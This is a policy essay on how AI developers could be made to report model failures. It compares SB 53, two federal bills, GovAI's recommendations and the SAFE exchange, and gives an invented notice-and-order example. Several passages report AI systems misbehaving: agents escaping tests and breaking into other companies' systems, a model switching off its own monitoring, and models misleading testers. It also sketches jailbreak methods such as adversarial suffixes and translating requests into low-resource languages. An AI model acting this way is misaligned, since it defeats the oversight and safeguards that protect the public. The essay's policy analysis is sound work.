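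The obvious criticism of California's exemption is that the public learns almost nothing. The exemption covers the whole report, whether or not anyone could exploit the failure, and it doesn't end when the developer fixes the problem. The anonymised annual summary won't show outsiders which company keeps having the same failure, or whether the state acted on it. This is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and researchers outside government can't check evidence they aren't allowed to see. They can read the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish, but developers write those themselves and may redact them.

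American medical-device regulation shows what such secrecy can hide. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* that the FDA had let some manufacturers send reports to a database the public couldn't search. That database had received 1.1 million reports since 2016. In 2016 the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked only the public figures would have badly underestimated the risk. There was no security reason to hide the reports, because nobody can exploit a description of a stapler that misfires. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports.

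AI laws could keep a report secret only while publishing it would be dangerous. A state could publish a report about a model that omits patients' allergies as soon as the clinics had been warned, with trade secrets removed, and hold back a report about a jailbreak until the developer had fixed it. Software and aviation regulators already do something similar. ENISA adds fixed flaws to a European database with the manufacturer's agreement, and EASA recommends publishing a security-sensitive airworthiness directive after its deadline has passed. Open-weight models are harder to handle because some copies will never get the fix. The state would have to decide whether a warning would help the people running those copies more than it would help attackers.

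### The compelled-speech objection

A developer in the United States might object that any reporting duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, under a test the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court declined to extend the test to notices that California required from pregnancy centres, but it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

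In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state published the reports. The court held that this reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects.

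A confidential report doesn't require a company to tell its customers anything it disagrees with, but the same court held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) that confidentiality does not make the First Amendment inapplicable. California had required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the state in confidence on request. The court cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision against California's collection of charities' donor lists, which were also supposed to stay private. But it added that requiring companies to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government might be acceptable. It objected to California's law because the "risk" was that children would see speech the state disliked.

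Confidentiality therefore helps a state defend an AI reporting law, because it lightens the developer's burden, but what the developer must say probably matters more. If a model drops allergies from 1 in 20 long records, that is a fact about a product, like a crack in a lug. Whether a chatbot's political answers are harmful is a matter of opinion about speech, and a duty to report on it would be much closer to the law the court blocked. Assessments of catastrophic risk fall in between, because they concern weapons and cyberattacks rather than ideas but still require the developer's judgement. A duty to report observations would be easier to defend than a duty to report conclusions, and the MD-11 case gives an independent reason to prefer it.

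The AI developer xAI raised this objection in a December 2025 lawsuit over a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

### Leaving out the exploit

A report about an exploitable flaw can often omit the exact prompt or code that triggers it. For a jailbreak, the developer could tell the regulator which versions are affected, which safeguards fail, how often the attack succeeds, whether anyone is known to be using it, and what the developer is doing in the meantime. If the regulator's database leaked, a thief would learn that the weakness existed but would still have to work out how to exploit it.

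The regulator also has to check the claim without having the exploit. It could supply its own list of forbidden questions and watch the developer run them with the secret prompt, then repeat the test after the fix. Another developer that needs to test its own model could get the prompt directly, under an agreement to keep it secret.

The experts argued in their letter that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. How true this is depends on the flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used an automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that, when added to a request, defeated the safeguards of several companies' models. A report could mention such a string without printing it, and readers would have to run their own search to find one that worked. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak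 GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, and got past the safeguards 79% of the time by trying several languages. Anyone who learns that the language matters can do the same with a translation program, so an early report that might circulate widely should mention only that rewording a request defeats the safeguards.

The allergy report has no exploit to remove. If its developer left out the 200-page threshold as a precaution, the clinics wouldn't know which summaries to recheck.

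## Forms the duty could take

Between June and November 2026, politicians, researchers and companies made at least seven proposals for how AI developers should report failures. If a model omitted patients' allergies, none of the proposals would clearly require its developer to report the fault before it had hurt, or nearly hurt, somebody. Only one would let an official restrict a dangerous model.

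### The proposals and where they stand

Two of the proposals are bills before the US House of Representatives. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. It would make developers report dangerous behaviour and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, who would also decide which models the law covers. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed Moran as the only sponsor. In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed the bill as "introduced".

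Six sponsors from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive reports. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

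The remaining proposals are requests, recommendations and drafts:

- In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it was the first major developer to seek changes to the law, which it had once opposed.
- Also in August, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a draft for public comment.
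- In September GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the state and EU rules.
- In October two researchers at the Citizens and Technology Lab proposed changes to reporting in New York (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).
- In November Singer and colleagues published a guide to implementing SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment. One of its writers now works for the California office that receives the reports.

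GovAI's recommendations cover the widest range of problems:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
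7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The table compares the five proposals that would create or change a duty to report. Singer and colleagues mainly advise California on how to use its existing law, and Matias and Zhang focus on which systems and companies a law should cover.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Does it cover testing? | Protection for the reporter | Power to order a fix |
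| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviours, thefts, capabilities and near misses | Secretary of Commerce, who informs congressional leaders | Yes, with a narrow exception | Strong limits on using the report against the developer | Only to enforce reporting |
| FRONTIER Act | Access to weights without permission, loss of control, some deception, or catastrophic harm | New under secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Limited access to reports | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risks |
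| OpenAI's request | Conduct that could breach a third party's security and confidential data | California | Yes | As in SB 53 | No |
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses | State and EU authorities | Yes | Pilot safe harbours | Compulsory plans to fix failures, with follow-up |
| SAFE | AI security incidents | The exchange and, after some data exposures, customers | If a security incident results | Confidential sharing | No |

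### What would trigger a report

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to the aviation duty to report what could happen. A developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something on the bill's list has occurred. The list includes capabilities as well as events, so if tests showed that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to report this even if nobody had asked for such help outside a test.

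The bill also defines near misses, but more narrowly than an airline would. An event counts only if luck, or somebody other than the developer, prevented the harm. If a user persuaded a model to write usable instructions for a weapon but had no intention of building it, the incident would probably be reportable. It would not be a near miss if the developer's filter had blocked the instructions, because the safeguard would have worked.

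Every item on the list concerns national security or large-scale public safety, so the list doesn't cover the allergy fault. The Secretary of Commerce could add other capabilities and incidents related to serious harm to public safety, and might add failures in medical use, but would have to think of doing so first.

The FRONTIER Act starts from the same four incidents as the state laws but removes the injury requirement from two of them. A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that either had happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that three of the four incidents would now be reportable without any harm.

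This duty would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. It might also have covered most of the 80 or more losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Each day of delay is a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that reported one incident 30 days late could owe $30 million. With such high penalties and no definition, developers would have good reason to report even minor incidents, such as an agent opening a forbidden web page.

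OpenAI's proposed definition, by contrast, is too narrow. It covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That includes the Hugging Face break-in but not the takeover of the German wiki, the visa applications or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where the models used pages that were open to anyone. A law with this definition would not have covered most kinds of misbehaviour that developers disclosed in 2026.

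### Failures during testing

SB 53 already covers some incidents in testing, though OpenAI's request has attracted attention because it would extend the law to models in training. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53 mainly because the law requires an injury. The more useful parts of the request are its definition, which doesn't require an injury, and a duty to monitor models during training for potential serious incidents. Such monitoring might have caught the attacks that Anthropic later found in its records. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill, has also called the outcome a mistake.

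The two federal bills differ on when a developer must report test results like the earlier example of a model that switches off its own monitoring in one run out of five. Under the FRONTIER Act, as under the state laws, the developer need not report deception in a test designed to elicit it. The AI Incident Reporting Act excuses the developer only if the model is also not in production and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would do something similar in real use.

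This is a better rule, because developers run such tests to find out what a model would do in real use. But the developer still decides whether the test was realistic. That can be hard even for an honest company if, as Matias and Zhang warn, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers. A regulator could ask for the test results along with the developer's reasons for discounting them, much as the FAA needed to see the cracked lug as well as Boeing's opinion of it.

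### Protection and its limits

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a developer's report, or documents the developer wrote solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. A patient could still sue using evidence from other sources. European aviation law similarly separates reporting from liability.

The bill also forbids any government to use the information "to regulate" the developer. Aviation has no such rule and could not work with one, because the FAA uses manufacturers' reports to decide when to issue airworthiness directives. The bill does let agencies use a report to respond to or prevent a risk to public safety. If an agency used this exception to restrict a model, the developer would call the restriction regulation. Legislators could avoid the dispute by stating that the bill protects developers from punishment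 but not from orders to correct a fault.

In his CircleID article, Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who criticised SAFE's lack of a neutral body like NASA, also objects to its dependence on confidentiality among participants. He argues that anyone with the weights and enough computers can build AI products. If the lessons stay among members, outsiders will repeat the same mistakes, and some of the harm will reach the members. Accascina would let a company correct errors in a published lesson and point out specific dangers, but would not let it decide alone whether publication was safe.

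Accascina also compares SAFE to the private body that took over managing internet names after 1998, which needed almost 20 years to gain international acceptance. The comparison is a little unfair because the SAFE draft was only two weeks old, but it suggests bringing in public institutions before the categories and procedures are settled. When a reader asked what SAFE could offer without any power over developers, Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common record.

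SAFE is the only proposal here with a fixed deadline for warning the people downstream. According to Cybersecurity Dive, participants would have to tell customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data, report to the exchange within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, subject to security concerns. The 72-hour deadline applies to data exposures, so it would not cover a failure such as a missing allergy.

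### Which proposals could compel a correction

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including what happens after a report. Most of the 2026 proposals provide only for learning from reports. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran's office describes the bill as a way for the government to learn when something goes wrong. The bill allows "corrective action" only to enforce the reporting rules, for instance by making a company hand over records it left out. It would not let the Secretary of Commerce order a change to the model.

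OpenAI's request, SAFE and the Carnegie guide don't add a power to order repairs either. GovAI goes further by recommending that developers plan a fix and that somebody check they carry it out. European aviation rules similarly require a manufacturer to propose what it will do about an unsafe condition. GovAI's approach would probably work well when a developer agrees that its model is dangerous, and less well when the developer thinks the fault is harmless.

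The exception is the FRONTIER Act, whose section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to identify the model, describe what makes it dangerous, set a timeline for compliance, state the conditions for lifting the order and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. An airworthiness directive contains nearly the same information. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

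Section 8's threshold is far higher than aviation's. As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The FAA's guideline for a large airliner is 3 expected deaths over the remaining life of the fleet. If a model's bad summaries killed one patient a week at different hospitals, section 8 would not apply, even though 52 people would die in a year.

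A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, although the Secretary can renew a final order after making a new finding. An AD normally stays in force until the FAA withdraws or replaces it. The time limits and the right to a prompt hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, protect developers from an official who acts on weak evidence. But if retraining takes six months, the Secretary would have to prove the danger again before the fault is fixed.

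For the largest developers, the bill adds licensed outside verifiers, who would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. This could help in cases like the MD-11 bearing, but the verifiers would assess only catastrophic risks.

Passing the bill would make several of the other proposals irrelevant. The bill bars states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The clause refers to "an AI model", with no minimum size, so a state might be unable to make the developer of a smaller model report a dangerous fault, even though federal law would not require a report either. A court could read the clause more narrowly, because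 its heading mentions only frontier AI.

### Four cases

Four cases illustrate these differences. In the first, testers find that a hosted model occasionally drops an allergy from a long medical record, but nobody has been hurt. In the second, a researcher finds a way to reword requests so that several companies' models give usable help with a weapon. In the third, agents escape from a test and break into another company's computers. In the fourth, clinics have downloaded a model with the allergy fault and run it themselves.

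The last row shows a duty modelled on section 21.3, extended to testing and combined with a power to issue orders like ADs.

| Option | Rare harmful response | Shared weakness | Loss of control in testing | Fault in open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No, unless Commerce adds it | Probably, as a near miss | Yes, within 7 days | No, unless Commerce adds it |
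| FRONTIER Act | No | Not as an incident, though a verifier might report it | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
| OpenAI's request | No | No | Yes, if confidential data was at risk | No |
| GovAI | Only after a near miss in use | Only after a near miss or an incident | Yes, perhaps with an independent investigation | Only if a near miss comes to light |
| SB 53 with Carnegie's guidance | No | No | Only after injury or certain deception | No |
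| SAFE | No | Perhaps, as a security finding | Yes, if the developer takes part | No |
| Matias and Zhang | After an incident, if medical use brings the model into scope | After an incident | Probably, since the agents act autonomously | After an incident, with reports from firms that use the model |
| Aviation-style duty | Yes, and clinics get an order | Yes, and the regulator has other developers test | Yes, and the regulator can halt the tests | Yes, with a public order to clinics |

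Nearly every proposal handles the escape from a test, which is unsurprising given the events of summer 2026. The proposals do worst on the two allergy cases.

When several developers' systems have the same weakness, a way for one developer to warn the others matters more than a regulator's order. Such a channel partly exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share exploitable flaws that bear on national security and public safety, but says it is unclear how they use it. FLARE-AI could give outsiders another way to report flaws, but at its release in July it delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

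The developer of an open-weight model may never hear about a failure, so Matias and Zhang want reports from across the supply chain, including from firms that build the model into products. They also want the law to select systems by their autonomy, their tool use and the setting they work in, because training compute is a poor guide to what an agent can do. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A law that covers only the largest models might not apply to those behind such a worm.

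### A specimen notice and order

The following documents are an illustration. The developer, the model and all the figures are invented. The developer sends this notice to a health regulator in confidence.

| Developer's notice | |
| --- | --- |
| Product and versions | Exemplar 4, hosted versions of 2 February and 6 April 2027. The developer has not tested versions that customers have fine-tuned. |
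| Failure and conditions | Summaries of medical records over 200 pages sometimes omit a drug allergy. |
| Observations | 12 omissions in 3,000 test records over 200 pages, and none in 3,000 shorter ones. One of the 12 summaries stated that the patient had no allergies. |
| Known harm | None, but the developer cannot see what happens to patients. |
| Cause | Unknown |
| Known deployers | 41 firms that sell to clinics. Other customers may use the model in the same way. |
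| Proposed correction | Retraining, with no reliable completion date |

The regulator then sends this order to the deployers.

| Order to deployers | |
| --- | --- |
| Product and versions | The Exemplar 4 versions above, and any model fine-tuned from them, when used to summarise patients' records |
| Unsafe condition | A summary may omit or deny a drug allergy, and a doctor who relies on it may prescribe a dangerous drug. |
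| Required action | (a) Stop using the model to summarise records over 200 pages. (b) Compare earlier summaries of such records with the allergies in the originals, and tell the clinic about any omission. (c) Report the number of omissions to the regulator. |
| Deadline | (a) 24 hours after receipt, (b) 14 days, (c) 21 days |
| Alternative means | With the regulator's approval, a deployer may continue if its version omits no allergies in 2,995 fresh test records, or if its staff check every summary and caught at least 99 of 100 planted omissions in a trial. |

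The order leaves out the test counts and the fact that the cause is unknown, since deployers can comply without them. The notice includes the one summary that described the patient as having no allergies, because it differs from the others and may be more dangerous. A doctor might ask the patient about allergies if the summary doesn't mention them, but might not after reading that there are none.

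"Product and versions" is the field most likely to cause problems. A deployer can check which hosted version it uses, but a clinic may not know which model is inside the software it bought. To deal with altered copies, the FRONTIER Act automatically extends its orders to models that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with others, and to later models trained largely on the named model's outputs. This is sensible for a dangerous capability, which such training can pass on, but for the allergy fault it could cover many models that summarise long records well.

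The regulator could easily describe the "unsafe condition" but would find it hard to justify that label with numbers. At the observed rate of 0.4%, if clinics summarised 50,000 long records a month, about 200 summaries would be missing an allergy. To estimate deaths as the FAA does, the regulator would also need to know how often a missing allergy leads to a fatal prescription, and it could only guess.

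The required action is simple and its deadline can be short because it limits how clinics use the model instead of repairing it. There is no deadline for a permanent fix because the developer doesn't know whether retraining will work. An airworthiness directive can order an interim measure for the same reason, but aircraft engineers usually have a better idea of how long the final repair will take.

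Allowing "alternative means" requires a test that the regulator trusts. Someone has to collect thousands of realistic long records, keep them away from developers and replace them once a developer has seen them. By the earlier calculation, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 records.

### What existing regulators could do

Regulators could impose some forms of the duty without a new law. NHTSA already uses its existing powers for robotaxis. The FDA could do the same if the summariser is a medical device, and the European Commission could use its existing powers against the developer of a large general-purpose model.

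California could also make fuller use of SB 53. Singer and colleagues count how to sort incident information among the state's main early decisions, and argue that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The text that Counsel Stack reproduces also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a researcher or a clinic need not wait for the developer to do so. A state could also require notice of known failure modes before buying AI for its own hospitals. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases, so this requirement could survive even if Congress overrode the state reporting laws.

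But a purchasing condition binds only companies that want the contract. It would take legislation to make every developer of a general-purpose model report a serious failure mode that has not yet hurt anyone, or to let a regulator send binding orders to all of a model's deployers. Kolt and colleagues list other things regulation could add to voluntary reporting, including legal safe harbours, money for government expertise, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. An agency can promise not to punish a company over what it reports, which may be enough for the pilots GovAI recommends, but it generally can't stop a patient from using the report in court.

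Many governments would have little to build on. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country without an AI regulator could begin with its health or transport authority, which already knows the operators in its field and often has the power to give them orders.
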